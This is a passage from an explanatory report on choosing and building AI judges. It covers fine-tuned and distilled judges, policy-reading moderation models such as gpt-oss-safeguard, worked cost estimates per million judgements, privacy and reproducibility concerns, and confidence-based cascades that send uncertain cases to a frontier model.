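| JudgeBench, code | Yes | 49.3 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench, ordinary chat | No | 59.4 | 61.0 |

Su and colleagues' fine-tuned judge gained 10 to 38 points in the fields it trained on and 1.6 points in ordinary chat. Some of the safety gain probably came from learning the basic task, since the untrained model scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. They compared the judge with other small judges rather than frontier models, so the results measure how much fine-tuning helps but not how close the judge comes to frontier models.

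The conventional way to train one judge for several fields is to mix their labels and use GRPO on all of them. In Su and colleagues' experiments, this made the judge worse at what it had already learned. A judge trained only on mathematics scored 96.4 percent on RewardBench's mathematics prompts. Accuracy on those prompts fell to 94.0 percent when code was added to the training data, and to 92.6 percent when safety was added too. The judge's chat accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 58.1 percent, slightly below the untrained model's.

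Their own method trains a separate specialist judge, called a teacher, for each field, and then combines the teachers' skills in a single student. The student writes a rationale, and the teacher for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

log q − log p,

where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.10 and training makes that token more likely. With the probabilities reversed, it is −1.10. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of its rationale, whereas GRPO gives it a single reward for the verdict. This preserved most of the specialists' skill but, as the chat result shows, did little for a field that had no specialist.

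Preference tests also combine skills that aren't apparent from their field labels. The student scored 5.3 points higher than the conventionally trained judge on one creative writing test and 2.8 points lower on another. A developer whose inputs fall outside the training fields would need to test either fine-tuned judge on those inputs before expecting it to have an advantage.

### A fine-tuned judge that reads the rules

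In content moderation, this problem arises because the rules often change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that an ordinary safety classifier is never given the written policy. It learns from examples that people labelled according to the policy, so changing the rules means collecting new labels and retraining. Gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. It comes in two sizes, about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes both as fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

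This design avoids many of the four early judges' problems. Fine-tuning taught gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever rules it receives, whereas JudgeLM learned one set of preferences and ignored new instructions. A developer can replace the policy without changing the weights. In 2026, for example, OpenAI released ready-made policies, written as prompts for the model, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

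On two public moderation datasets, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives these F1 scores, in percent.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without this fine-tuning | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 79.9 | 82.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the larger model by 2.6 and 2.5 points, leaving it slightly worse than GPT-5 on ToxicChat and better on the other dataset. In an internal OpenAI test with several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are low, so following several written policies accurately is still hard for these models.

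OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning can take a lot of time and computation. A judge that reads the rules is therefore most useful when the rules change often or labels are scarce. When the rules are stable and labels are plentiful, a classifier that doesn't write out its reasoning may be more accurate and use less computation.

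### What a million judgements cost

Suppose a frontier API charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, though actual prices vary by model and change often. Reading 1,500 tokens of prompt, instructions and answers would cost $0.006. A 1,000-token rationale would add $0.02, while a five-token verdict would add $0.0001. Each judgement would therefore cost $0.026 with a rationale and $0.0061 without, or $26,000 and $6,100 per million judgements. As a rough check, the prices in *RankJudge* imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro costs more than $0.023 per judgement.

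Fine-tuning a reasoning judge as Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did would cost between $1,600 and $3,040, assuming GPUs rent for $2 an hour. They first trained their judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's rationales, which took about 10 hours per pass through the data on 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs. The best reasoning judges needed two or three passes, or 160 to 240 GPU-hours. The team then ran GRPO on 32 GPUs, which took about 20 hours per 100 steps. The best results came after 100 to 200 steps, or another 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours.

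The labels cost money too. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 rationales from gpt-oss-120b, a model they could run themselves. Buying that many from a frontier API at $0.026 each would cost about $4,300, more than the training itself.

They reserved 32 GPUs for about 120 hours to run the finished judge while training a policy for 1,200 steps. That is 3,840 GPU-hours, or $7,680. If their batch size of 1,024 is the number of answers, the judge scored about 1.2 million answers, at a cost of $6,250 per million judgements. If it is the number of prompts, with eight answers to each, the judge scored about 9.8 million answers, at about $780 per million.

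| Judge | Cost before the first judgement | Cost per million judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier API, 1,000-token rationale | None | $26,000 |
| Frontier API, verdict only | None | $6,100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, at the price in *RankJudge* | None | $2,300 |
| Fine-tuned reasoning judge | $5,900–7,300 | $780–6,250 |

On these assumptions, the fine-tuned judge becomes cheaper than frontier rationales after about 230,000 to 370,000 judgements. Compared with frontier verdicts alone, it needs at least 1.1 million judgements to break even, and at the higher hosting cost it never breaks even. The estimates leave out failed training runs, human labels for testing and salaries, and a few weeks of an engineer's time could easily cost more than all the computation. Discounts for processing requests in bulk would lower the API costs. The judge's GPUs probably sat idle while the policy was updating, so using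 them more fully would lower the hosting costs.

Training a policy takes so many judgements that calling a frontier model through an API quickly becomes impractical. Frontier-model rationales for Liu and colleagues' single run would have cost between $32,000 and $256,000. Comparing two models on 2,000 prompts would cost $52, so there is no financial reason to train a judge for that.

A small judge can also lose some of its cost advantage by writing long responses. Su and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 4,395 tokens per judgement. In *RankJudge*, many mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5 wrote 934 and ranked second.

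Frontier judges don't always need to write a rationale either. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), judges read two dialogues and decide which was between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9 percent with maximum reasoning and 77.6 percent with none. In the legal test, long reasoning raised Claude's score by 0.7 points. At the assumed prices, a 1,000-token rationale makes each judgement about 4.3 times as expensive, which is poor value for gains this small. It could still be worthwhile in mathematics or code, where earlier experiments with smaller judges found gains of 10 points or more.

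### Copying the frontier model

Distillation offers some of a frontier model's judgement at a small judge's running cost, and most of the fine-tuned judges in this section use it to some extent. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgements, and the legal judge was trained on GPT-5.2's. Liu and colleagues found that the teacher's rationales can matter as well as its scores.

A distilled judge can also share its teacher's mistakes, as the one discussed above seemed to. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns more generally that using one family of judges for both training and final evaluation makes the evaluation circular. A developer who distils a judge from one provider's model needs human labels, or at least a judge from another family, to evaluate the result. Human labels are safer because judges from different families can share a weakness.

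Training a judge on a frontier model's rationales may also breach the provider's terms of service. Major providers commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and it may not be obvious whether an in-house judge counts as one. Developers should check the current terms before they collect rationales. Using an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence mostly avoids this problem.

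### Privacy, outages and retired models

Some users can't send their data to an outside company, for example because it contains medical records or a client's legal documents. Huang and colleagues give privacy as one of the two main reasons developers began to fine-tune their own judges. The other is reproducibility, since API users can't inspect the model or keep a copy of it.

Providers also retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat an evaluation with the same judge. If a team switches to a newer judge during a project, scores may rise because the judge changed rather than because the evaluated models improved. The team can check for this by scoring a few hundred old answers with both judges before the old one is retired.

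An API can fail during a study as well. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four API models judged whether AI agents had completed programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. The researchers based their main analysis on the other three judges instead of reporting another model's verdicts under Claude's name.

Users who want their own copy of the judge's weights, for privacy or reproducibility, don't have to fine-tune a model. They can download a large open-weight model and prompt it as they would a frontier model. In the legal test, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was not fine-tuned as a judge, scored 5.3 points below Claude Opus 4.7 but above every fine-tuned judge. It needs much more hardware than an 8-billion-parameter model.

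### Paying only for the doubtful cases

A user can also combine a cheap local judge with an expensive API model. In CascadedEval, a method from Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned judge evaluates every input, and GPT-4 re-evaluates the half on which that judge was least confident. Sending only half the inputs to GPT-4 roughly halves the API bill.

The measure of confidence starts from entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it out. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67. Huang and colleagues average the entropy over all the tokens in the judge's output, then subtract the same quantity for the model from which the judge started:

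calibrated uncertainty = entropy of the judge − entropy of its base model.

The subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, which should be high only on inputs like the fine-tuning data. It made little difference to the results. On the half of the inputs with the highest confidence by each measure, JudgeLM's average went from 65.4 with plain entropy to 65.3 with the calibrated version, and Auto-J's went from 59.5 to 60.2.

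The table shows average accuracy in percent over four test sets, at least one of them outside each judge's training data.

| Judge | Alone | With half the inputs sent to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |

Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have closed half the gap, giving about 74 percent. Choosing the half by confidence closed around 85 percent of the gap for JudgeLM and 83 percent for Auto-J. The largest improvement was on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, where JudgeLM rose from 82.8 to 96.4 percent.

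A cascade can't catch errors that the first judge makes with high confidence. CascadedEval's tests didn't include LLMBar, where all four early judges systematically preferred the polished wrong answer. A judge with this bias may have high confidence in its wrong choices, and the cascade would then never send those cases to GPT-4. Xue and colleagues' trigger for long reasoning has the same weakness.

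A better local judge also reduces the need for a cascade. A more recent system sends uncertain cases from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this system at its best setting scored 91.6 percent on RewardBench and 81.9 percent on RM-Bench. Their judge scored 92.0 and 87.9 percent without calling another model, although it started from a newer base model.

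At the assumed API prices, sending half of one million inputs to a frontier model for rationales costs $13,000, and sending a fifth costs $5,200. Running the local judge on all one million adds to either figure. The right share depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the API judges fewer cases, so users have to test for it on their own data. More API calls don't always improve accuracy. On PandaLM's test set, accuracy first rose and then fell slightly as GPT-4 judged more of the cases.

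### A rule for choosing

The first step is to collect human labels for a few hundred inputs like those the judge will see. With 400 labeled inputs, a score near 80 percent has a standard error of 2 points, which is small enough to detect most of the differences that would justify the extra cost. The user can then try a frontier model with and without reasoning, and a cheaper open-weight model, before training anything. If reference answers or written rules exist, every model tested should get them.

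For fewer than about 200,000 judgements, the best API model is usually the sensible choice, especially when the inputs are varied or come from a field without labels. If its score barely changes without a rationale, the user can save most of the money by asking for only the verdict. Users who can't send their data outside the organisation need the strongest open-weight model their hardware can run.

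Fine-tuning makes sense when the volume is much larger, the task is stable and thousands of good labels are available. A verdict-token or scalar judge is the cheapest option and may be accurate enough on familiar inputs. A reasoning judge is worth the extra cost if it is clearly more accurate on the labelled sample, which is most likely in mathematics, code or logic. If the rules change every few months, using a model that takes the rules as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoids repeated training.

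A cascade suits a high-volume task in which most inputs are familiar and some are not. Its user should send a small random sample of the confident cases to the frontier model, or preferably to people. If the judge is confident on half of a million inputs, checking one in fifty of those verdicts takes 10,000 calls to the frontier model, which cost $260 at the assumed API price. A rise in disagreement on that sample is an early sign that the inputs have moved away from the judge's training data.
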